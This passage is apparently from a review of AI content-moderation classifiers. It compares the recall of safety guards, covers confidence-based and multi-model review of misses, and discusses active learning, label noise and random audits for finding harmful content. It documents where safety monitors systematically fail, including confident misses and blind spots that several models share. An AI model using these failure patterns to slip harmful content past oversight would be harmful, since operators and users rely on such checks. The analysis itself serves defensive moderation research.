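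Some of the misses may come from errors in the labels. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as how hostile the author seemed, and fixed rules turned the scores into labels. When five people checked 200 examples, their majority verdict agreed with the labels 82% of the time for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions. Gemini's accuracy and recall on Civil Comments imply that at most about 11% of the comments were labelled harmful in intent. If even a small share of the harmless comments were wrongly labelled harmful, they could make up much of that group, and a system that correctly passed them would be counted as missing them.

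The models also differed in how readily they flagged content. On X-Sensitive, a collection of social media posts, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B caught 99% of the practical instructions, while Gemini caught 20%. But Llama's accuracy was 79%, compared with Gemini's 98%, so it must have flagged many harmless posts.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at texts that showed harmful intent but contained no instructions, or contained instructions but showed no harmful intent. The models got both verdicts right for only 6 to 53% of these texts, depending on the model and dataset. Llama, for example, flagged a question about how to get away with murder for both intent and instructions, although the question gives no instructions. Better models have similar trouble applying several policies at once. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% on the test that requires a correct verdict under every policy, according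 to the company's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*.

### The recall of current guards

Harsh and colleagues compared 14 guards and moderation classifiers on the same 79,331 items. The table shows overall recall and precision, and recall for three of the eight kinds of harm.

| Guard | Weights | Recall | Precision | Violence | Profanity | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
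| Qwen Guard | 4B | 84% | 69% | 98% | 76% | 73% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8B | 77% | 75% | 96% | 85% | 61% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 74% | 73% | 97% | 56% | 58% |
| MD-Judge | 7B | 71% | 73% | 99% | 43% | 68% |
| Granite Guardian | 8B | 69% | 77% | 90% | 83% | 52% |
| DynaGuard | 8B | 67% | 77% | 91% | 48% | 57% |
| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 64% | 76% | 84% | 77% | 24% |
| EthicalEye | 0.27B | 60% | 67% | 19% | 92% | 44% |
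| PoliteGuard | 0.11B | 59% | 57% | 40% | 83% | 44% |
| GuardReasoner | 3B | 51% | 74% | 88% | 19% | 51% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45% | 82% | 70% | 14% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33% | 79% | 81% | 12% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 25% | 81% | 37% | 9% | 11% |
| MetaHateBERT | 0.11B | 16% | 65% | 4% | 21% | 9% |

Qwen Guard came first partly because of a scoring choice. It can label an item safe, unsafe or controversial, and Harsh and colleagues counted controversial items as unsafe. If they had counted them as safe, its recall would have been 47%, which would have ranked tenth, and its precision would have been 89%.

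The kind of harm predicts misses fairly well for guards built on large language models. All eleven had their lowest recall on either profanity or threats, and their highest on either violence or suicide and self-harm. The three small classifiers (EthicalEye, PoliteGuard and MetaHateBERT) showed nearly the opposite pattern, with high recall on profanity or harassment and low recall on violence. Test results from ten of the language-model guards would have been enough to guess the weak points of the eleventh, but not those of EthicalEye.

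These weak points may reflect the labels more than the harms. The profanity and threat items come from a collection labelled by an automatic toxicity scorer, and that collection supplied 73% of the harmful items. Most of the violence items and all of the suicide and self-harm items come from a collection labelled by people. Many policies also allow swearing, so a guard that passes it may be following its own policy.

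### Low confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own verdict. If misses tend to have low confidence, operators can send the least confident verdicts to human reviewers. To test whether they do, Hu set aside the least confident half of each model's verdicts and measured the error rate on the other half. The last column is calculated from his error rates, and a random split would give 50%.

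| Model | Error rate, all items | Error rate, more confident half | Share of errors in less confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |

Confidence helps to find errors, but using it to choose half of all verdicts for review still leaves 16 to 38% of the errors in place. No large platform could review that much content.

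The table also combines misses and false alarms. Llama's errors are nearly all false alarms, so its result is weak evidence about misses. OLMo is the better test because about 85% of its errors are misses, and confidence was a worse guide to its errors than to any other model's. When Hu ranked items within each of the seven benchmarks separately, the error rate in OLMo's more confident half fell from 24.7% to 19.3%. OLMo's confident errors therefore seem to cluster in particular kinds of content. On BeaverTails, it missed 94% of the harmful items.

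Developers can correct a model's overconfidence by rescaling its probabilities, which Hu found cut the gap between confidence and accuracy to between a third and a sixth of its original size. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the items, so a confident miss stays just as far down the review list. Confidence also helps little with guards that score almost every item near zero or one, as the reasoning guard Na examined does.

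### Disagreement between models

A second model can reveal misses that the first model made with confidence. Qwen Guard had the highest recall overall, but it missed 70 of the 154 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, one of the collections that Harsh and colleagues used. The next four guards in the ranking caught all 154, so comparing Qwen Guard's verdicts with those of any one of them would have revealed all 70 misses.

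The collection contains no harmless prompts, so it can't be used to calculate how many harmless items such a comparison would send to reviewers. Hu's results for ToxiGen can, because they cover 100 harmful and 100 harmless statements. OLMo missed 72 of the harmful statements and allowed 99 of the harmless ones. Mistral flagged all the harmful statements, but also 61 harmless ones. Reviewing every statement that OLMo allowed and Mistral flagged would find all 72 misses, but reviewers would also have to check 60 or 61 harmless statements. In total, they would check about 77% of everything OLMo allowed.

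Gemma would work better as the second model. It missed two of the harmful statements and flagged 33 harmless ones, so reviewers would find at least 70 of OLMo's misses by checking roughly 104 statements. But an operator with access to Gemma could replace OLMo with it. Comparing models saves money mainly when the better model is too expensive to run on everything, as in Google's ad review. The operator then needs another way to choose which content the better model reviews.

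The two models also have to make different mistakes. Retraining a classifier with another random seed, for instance, reveals only a small share of its errors. Hu also measured confidence by asking each model the same question five times and checking how well its answers agreed. For all six models, this measure ranked errors worse than the model's stated probabilities did.

Comparing models cannot reveal a mistake they all make. Agarwal and colleagues warn that human checks can fail in the same way, because a platform's reviewers and auditors often share the rulebook, training and tools behind its automated system. If the reviewers, auditors and system all misapply the policy in the same way, the audit will show high accuracy and few appeals will succeed.

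### Distance from training examples

A classifier should be more likely to miss harmful content that is unlike anything in its training data. The evidence for this mostly concerns whole categories of content. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four kinds of harm, missed 50% of all harmful items in Hu's tests, including most of those in BeaverTails, which covers 14 kinds. WildGuard, which covers more kinds of harm, missed 11%, although its training data overlapped with one of the test collections.

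Reading a moderation service's policy is an easy way to predict some of its misses. In tests by Kang and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 0.5% of the items that broke the EU's data protection law, while LLM Guard caught 74.5%. If a service's policy doesn't list privacy among the harms it covers, customers should expect it to miss nearly all such violations.

Distance from the training data is less promising for ranking individual posts. Most unusual posts are harmless, so a list of the furthest posts would contain mainly acceptable content. Distances in high-dimensional data are also too similar to rank posts reliably. Google's ad review instead searched for images close to known violations, which finds misses that resemble known harm but overlooks the unfamiliar ones that distance is supposed to predict.

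### Rarity

The number of training examples of each kind of harm predicts misses only roughly. Lenin and colleagues' guard did badly in Hindi even though its training data included Hindi, and Choi and colleagues' guard hardly needed its specialist examples to judge replies. Profanity is common online, but it was among the harms missed most often in the 14-model comparison, probably because the guards' policies tolerate it.

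Counting how often each kind of harm appears in the training data also can't identify kinds that are absent from it. A Good–Turing estimate gives the total share of content that belongs to those absent kinds, but it doesn't show what they are.

### Whether complicated boundaries cause misses

Boundary theory predicts that errors are most common where allowed and forbidden content are most alike. Many of the misses in working systems fit this prediction. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 missed 19% of explicit harm and 83% of implicit harm, which looks more like ordinary text. But implicit harm also tends to have fewer training examples, less consistent labels and more variation between policies, and any of these could produce the same pattern.

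The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the boundary. When the criterion changed but the texts and the model stayed the same, Gemini's recall on Civil Comments fell from 91% to 25%. However, the criteria also differed in how many texts they forbade, how reliable their labels were and probably how familiar they were to the model. Nobody measured whether the boundary for harmful intent was more complicated than the one for offensive wording. The models received a description of each criterion but no labelled examples, so the experiment can't show how many labels each boundary needs.

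Gunturi and colleagues' results suggest that similar wording alone does not make it hard for a classifier to learn to tell two kinds of post apart. The boundary between racist posts and accounts of racism may be quite simple in RoBERTa's internal representation.

Confident misses are also hard to explain by a complicated boundary alone. A classifier that learned roughly the right boundary but smoothed over its finer bends should make most of its misses near the boundary it learned, with low confidence. But over a third of OLMo's errors were in the more confident half of its verdicts, and it missed nearly everything harmful in BeaverTails. The BeaverTails result suggests that the model learned a different definition of harm from the policy's, or that it never learned about those kinds of harm.

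In moderation systems, complicated boundaries are associated with misses, but no experiment has shown that the boundaries cause the misses. The controlled evidence for a causal effect still comes from artificial data such as the intertwined spirals, where Kienitz and colleagues could change the boundary while keeping everything else the same.

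## Choosing which examples to label

When developers label randomly chosen posts, most are ones the classifier already gets right. Active learning means choosing which examples to label, usually those that are hardest for the current model to classify. MIT CSAIL's *Growing or Compressing Datasets* contrasts active learning with core-set selection, which shrinks a dataset to a representative subset.

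A common procedure is to train a model on a few random examples, score the unlabelled items, label those with the least certain scores, and repeat. *Applying LLMs to Active Learning* (2025) tried this on toxic comments, with labels from an OpenAI GPT model. It started with 50 random comments and added the five least certain in each round. Performance began to level off in the 19th round, after 145 labels. This doesn't by itself show that selection helped, because performance can also level off early when the comments are chosen at random.

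### Searching for a threshold

A simple case shows how much choosing which posts to label can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose posts are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the policy forbids everything above some unknown point. The developer wants a threshold that misclassifies at most one post in 1,000.

In a random sample of 1,000 labelled posts, the highest allowed post and the lowest forbidden one are about 0.002 apart on average. A threshold halfway between them is then off by at most 0.001, so the developer needs on the order of 1,000 random labels for that accuracy.

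A developer who chooses which posts to label can start with one at 0.5. If that post is allowed, the boundary is higher and the next post to label is at 0.75, and if it is forbidden, the next is at 0.25. Each label halves the range that contains the boundary, so after ten labels the range is 1/1,024 wide and any threshold inside it meets the target. For an error of one in a million, the developer would need about a million random labels but only 20 chosen ones.

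### Why the saving is usually smaller

Repeated halving depends on every label being correct. A wrong label sends the search into the wrong half, and later labels can't correct the mistake. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 11%.

The developer could ask 15 people about each post and take the majority verdict. This would take 150 labels, and all ten verdicts would then be right about 96% of the time. But it works only if people make mistakes independently and each person is more likely to be right than wrong on every post. In moderation, people tend to disagree most about borderline posts, which active learning selects. If labellers are evenly split on a post, adding more labellers doesn't help.

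Complicated boundaries also reduce the saving. On a line the boundary is a single point, but in more dimensions it passes through many places, and each may need its own labels. In the earlier square of 10,000 cells, labelling only the cells on the boundary would take a hundredth of the labels. In ten dimensions, with four cells in each direction, the boundary crosses about a quarter of the 4^10 cells, so even perfect selection would save only three quarters of the labels, unless the boundary had a simple pattern that the learner could use.

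### Google's method for unsafe ads

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google selects ads for experts to label. A language model first reads a description of the forbidden content, such as clickbait, and labels a large collection of ads. This model was not trained on the task and misses much of the clickbait.

The system then groups similar ads into clusters, separately for ads labelled clickbait and ads labelled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confusing the two. The system finds the closest pairs of ads with opposite labels in these overlaps and sends them to experts. If the experts can't review every pair, it favours pairs that cover a wider range of ads.

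Google randomly divides the experts' labels into a set for training the model and a set for testing it. The retrained model labels the ads again, and the process repeats until the model's labels match the experts' as closely as the experts' labels match each other, or until the model stops improving.

Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

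κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people each flag 5% of ads. If they flagged ads independently, they would agree on 90.5% of them, mostly by both passing harmless ones. If they actually agree on 95%, κ is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or only 0.47.

Google compared models trained on its selected ads with models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. It used two tasks and two sizes of its Gemini Nano model. The table shows how closely each model agreed with the experts.

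| Task | Model size | Selected training ads | κ, crowd labels | κ, selected ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 1.8 billion weights | About 400 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Simpler | 3.25 billion weights | About 400 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion weights | About 250 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion weights | About 250 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved on both tasks, while the smaller one only matched its earlier performance, though with far fewer labels. The smaller model's low scores suggest that its own limits mattered more than the choice of examples to label. No model came close to the agreement between experts, which was 0.81 on the simpler task and 0.78 on the harder one.

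The number of training labels fell 250-fold to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger production models, for which Google gives no scores. The experts also labelled about 250 test ads for the simpler task and 150 for the harder one, so the simpler task took about 650 labelled ads in total.

Selection may account for only part of the improvement, because Google changed three things at once. Experts replaced crowdworkers, the share of forbidden ads in the training data rose from about 5% to about 40%, and the ads came from the boundary instead of a general collection. A model trained on 400 random ads with expert labels would have helped separate these effects. Google also doesn't show that the crowd-trained models needed all 100,000 labels. If their performance levelled off after a few thousand, as NVIDIA's did, they would have performed as well with far fewer labels.

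### Matched safe and unsafe images

A classifier trained on a small set of examples is especially likely to learn an irrelevant difference between safe and unsafe images. If all the unsafe photographs happen to be taken at night, for example, it may learn to flag dark images. Including pairs of images that differ only in the forbidden feature prevents this.

*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) built such pairs by editing unsafe photographs. GPT-4o wrote an instruction for removing the unsafe part, such as a weapon, and an image editor made the change. GPT-4o then answered yes-or-no questions to check that the edit had removed the unsafe part and changed nothing else. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by hand, leaving 1,510 pairs.

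To test the pairs as training data, the researchers started with 2 to 32 images per class and added safe versions of the unsafe images. They trained linear probes on features from several pretrained image models and tested the probes on unedited photographs. Probes trained with pairs did better than probes trained on unpaired images. Some of the gain may come from the extra training images. Each pair also contains more information than two labels, because the editing process uses a written explanation of why the original image is unsafe.

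The pairs were also hard for general-purpose models, whose most common mistake was to call both images safe. GPT-4o caught 46% of the unsafe images in the original collection but only 39% of those in the pairs. This is probably because the images that the editor could make safe with a small change had subtler harms. The resemblance between paired images can't explain the drop, since the model judged each image separately and recall counts only the unsafe ones.

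### Examples on which models disagree

A developer can also generate new borderline cases and keep the ones that models disagree about. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for images in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*. One model reads the policy and proposes a scene that might be hard to judge, such as puppies displayed like goods in a vending machine. An image generator draws the scene. The model being improved and three rater models then judge it.

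The system keeps an image if the raters unanimously contradict the model, or if the raters disagree with each other. In the second case, the raters see each other's arguments and vote again. If they are still divided, three stronger models decide the label by majority vote.

When the model classifies a new image, the system finds the four most similar labelled examples and puts them in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The table shows the miss rates when those four came from 50 selected images and when they came from 350 ordinary generated ones.

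| Prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| No policy or examples | 87.5% | – |
| Policy only | 41.3% | 72.8% |
| Policy and four ordinary examples | 29.7% | 60.7% |
| Policy and four selected examples | 24.5% | 51.5% |

The selected examples worked better than a pool seven times larger, and Gemini's precision stayed at 97%. The miss rates are high because the test contained only images that an older Gemini model had misjudged without a policy. Of these 918 images, 872 were unsafe, so the test is a weak measure of false alarms.

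For Gemini 3 Flash, the uncertainty ranges for the selected and ordinary examples overlap slightly. Liu and colleagues also didn't test a pool of 50 ordinary images, which would have shown how much the size of the pool mattered. In a smaller test on 98 unsafe images, the model missed 38 when given similar ordinary examples, 38 when given random examples from the combined pool, and 27 when given similar selected examples.

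The benefit was much smaller on a private set of more than 3,000 real ads. Adding the policy lowered the miss rate by 56.6 percentage points, and adding the selected examples lowered it by another 2.8. With ordinary examples, the miss rate was slightly higher than with the policy alone. Google had already refined that policy repeatedly, which may have left less for examples to clarify. On the public test, examples made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash when an older family of models had generated and labelled them.

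### Synthetic text that an earlier guard missed

For text, a language model can write the training examples. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) generated harmful chatbot replies at four levels of severity, from general discussion of a harmful subject to directly usable instructions. Human reviewers checked a few hundred replies at each level. *BingoGuard* then trained a separate generator on each level's replies to write many more.

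Yin and colleagues trained BingoGuard, which is based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on the resulting collection of 54,897 examples, which also included prompts from existing datasets. BingoGuard had a higher F1 than Llama Guard 3 on eight of nine public tests, including WildGuard's replies, where it scored 0.801 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.702. Both guards have the same starting model and prompt format, so they attribute the difference to the training data. But some of BingoGuard's prompts came from the training portions of the same collections as the tests, and Meta trained Llama Guard 3 for its own policy. The gap may therefore reflect a closer match to the tests as well as the value of synthetic text.

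An experiment in the paper is better evidence that selecting examples helps. After training a first version of the guard, the researchers used it to classify the other generated replies to each prompt. When it labelled a harmful one safe, they replaced the original reply in the training set with that one. The number of examples stayed the same, but average F1 on three public tests rose from 0.821 to 0.841. On the paper's own test, the share of harmful replies caught rose from 75.9% to 79.2%. With a smaller starting model, the gains were about one point on each measure.

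### Agreement between labellers

Selected examples are useful only if their labels are reliable. Krause and Chang found that Google's labels consistently beat crowd labels only when agreement (κ) was above about 0.8. Agreement is often lower than that.

For BingoGuard, six people labelled the severity of 200 replies on a five-level scale that includes "safe", with at least three people labelling each reply. Cohen's kappa between the final label and one randomly chosen annotator's label was 0.57. People can easily disagree about neighbouring levels, and Krippendorff's alpha, which treats those disagreements as smaller errors, was 0.67.

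*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports labels for 27,819 requests and chatbot answers, many of which included images. For each one, annotators chose whether to allow the content, add a warning, ask for more information or refuse. Two annotators agreed 85.5% of the time (κ = 0.755). When they disagreed, a senior annotator and a model each proposed an answer, and three other annotators voted without knowing which proposal came from the model.

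A model can also supply the labels. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano with human labels in two public datasets. The model agreed with the human labels on 91.9% of items in PKU-SafeRLHF and 93.0% in WildGuardMix, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.838 and 0.766 respectively. From these figures, chance agreement works out to about 50% in PKU-SafeRLHF and 70% in WildGuardMix. A κ from one dataset is therefore hard to compare with one from another, particularly if the tasks also have different numbers of categories.

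### What wrong labels cost

If labels are wrong at random with probability η, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many. Suppose that, on the items where two classifiers disagree, the better one is right 60% of the time and the worse one 40%, a lead of 20 percentage points. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the better classifier matches the label on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of these items and the worse one on 44%, so the lead shrinks to 12 points. In general, label errors multiply the lead by 1 − 2η.

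The random variation in the measured lead stays about the same, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. To detect a lead 0.6 times as large, the developer needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8 times as many labels. The factor is 1.6 at an error rate of 10% and 25 at 40%. If half the labels are wrong, no number of labels is enough.

When harmful and harmless items are equally common and labellers make both kinds of error equally often, κ between their labels and the correct ones equals 1 − 2η, so random errors multiply the number of labels needed by 1/κ². Google's crowdworkers agreed with the experts at a κ of 0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the harder one, measured on selected ads that were roughly balanced. Random errors at those rates would multiply label needs by about three and six, which can't explain a difference of 250 or 400 times. Shared misunderstandings might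 explain more of it, because labels that are wrong in the same way don't average out.

Labelling errors also do more damage when harmful content is rare. Suppose a million posts include 1,000 harmful ones, and labellers get 1% of each kind wrong. They correctly label 990 harmful posts, but also label 9,990 harmless posts as harmful, so only 9% of the posts labelled harmful are harmful. A sample with a larger share of harmful posts avoids much of this problem, which is another reason Google's 40% share may have helped.

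Some training methods can limit the damage from wrong labels. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) combined active learning with a search for unreliable labels and tested the combination on film reviews. The method scored 92.8 with 20% of the labels wrong and 91.7 with 40% wrong. Without the step that selects examples during training, the scores fell to 87.7 and 71.2.

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between labelling more items and collecting more labels for each one. If labels are wrong at random 20% of the time, a majority vote of three people is wrong 10.4% of the time. By the formula, 1,000 items with three labels each are equivalent to about 630 perfectly labelled items, while 3,000 items with one label each are equivalent to about 1,080, so labelling more items is better for training in this case. Repeated labels make more sense for scarce harmful examples and for test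 items. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* simulated this choice for test sets with 100 to 50,000 items and one to 500 raters per item.

### Harms that the selection never reaches

Active learning can find a boundary precisely and still miss a whole kind of harm. Suppose the policy on the line forbids posts above 0.7 and those between 0.20 and 0.21. The search starts at 0.5, finds an allowed post and moves up. It never selects a post below 0.5 for labelling, so it misses the lower forbidden range, which contains 1% of all posts. A random sample of 1,000 posts would include about ten from that range.

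The methods for finding borderline examples have the same weakness. Google's system looks for ads labelled benign that resemble ads labelled clickbait. If the first model labels a new kind of clickbait benign, and it doesn't resemble the ads the model flags, no expert will see it. NVIDIA's search for hard examples left out any that its guard always judged wrongly.

In the image study, the main model under test and the three initial raters were all versions of Gemini 3 Flash. If all four miss the same kind of harm, the system will not select images that contain it. Of 392 generated images in one run, the raters unanimously contradicted the model on only seven and disagreed with each other on 38. BingoGuard's method discards some harms that its models all miss, because when the new guard, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 all call a generated reply safe, the researchers assume that it is and restore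 the original example.

Confident misses are common in some models, so developers also need ways to find harmful content that don't depend on the classifier's scores.

### Random audits and user reports

In a random audit, reviewers label a random sample of the content that the classifier allowed. Every kind of miss can appear in the sample, whatever score the classifier gave it. Reviewers can also use the sample to estimate the overall miss rate, which they can't do with the selected examples because those are unusually hard.

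The drawback is that reviewers have to read about 25,000 allowed posts to find ten misses, based on the earlier estimate of one miss in every 2,500.

Operators can label fewer posts by sampling suspicious ones more heavily, provided every post has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Suppose a site has a million posts that its classifier allowed. Reviewers check one in ten of the 50,000 with the highest classifier scores and one in 100 of the other 950,000, or 14,500 in all. If they find 18 harmful posts in the first group and two in the second, the estimated total is 18 × 10 + 2 × 100 = 380. If that estimate is right, a uniform sample of the same size would contain only five or six harmful posts on average.

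The two low-scoring misses account for more than half of the estimate, so it is imprecise. But they are the most useful misses for training, because selecting posts with uncertain scores would not have found them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which a language model labels the sampled posts. This makes audits cheaper, but the audit can overlook harmful posts that both the classifier and the language model miss, so human reviewers would need to check some of the posts that the language model labels safe.

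User reports can reveal harms too rare for an audit to find, because millions of people see the content. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, the company acted on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024, partly because its Gemini model helps process them. Outside investigations can also find what a company missed. NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Deceptive Ads Evade Google's Safeguards, Study Finds* describes ads, including fake virus warnings, that got past Google's checks.

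User reports also miss some harmful content. According to the study of prevalence measurement, people under-report many harms, don't report content they were looking for, and file too few reports of rare harms for reliable statistics. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon is unlikely to report a helpful answer.

One confirmed report or audit finding can lead to many useful labels. The developer can search for similar posts or have a language model write variants, as Rapid Response did with one example from each family of attacks. Experts can then also label the most similar harmless posts, so that the classifier learns to tell them apart from the new kind of harm.
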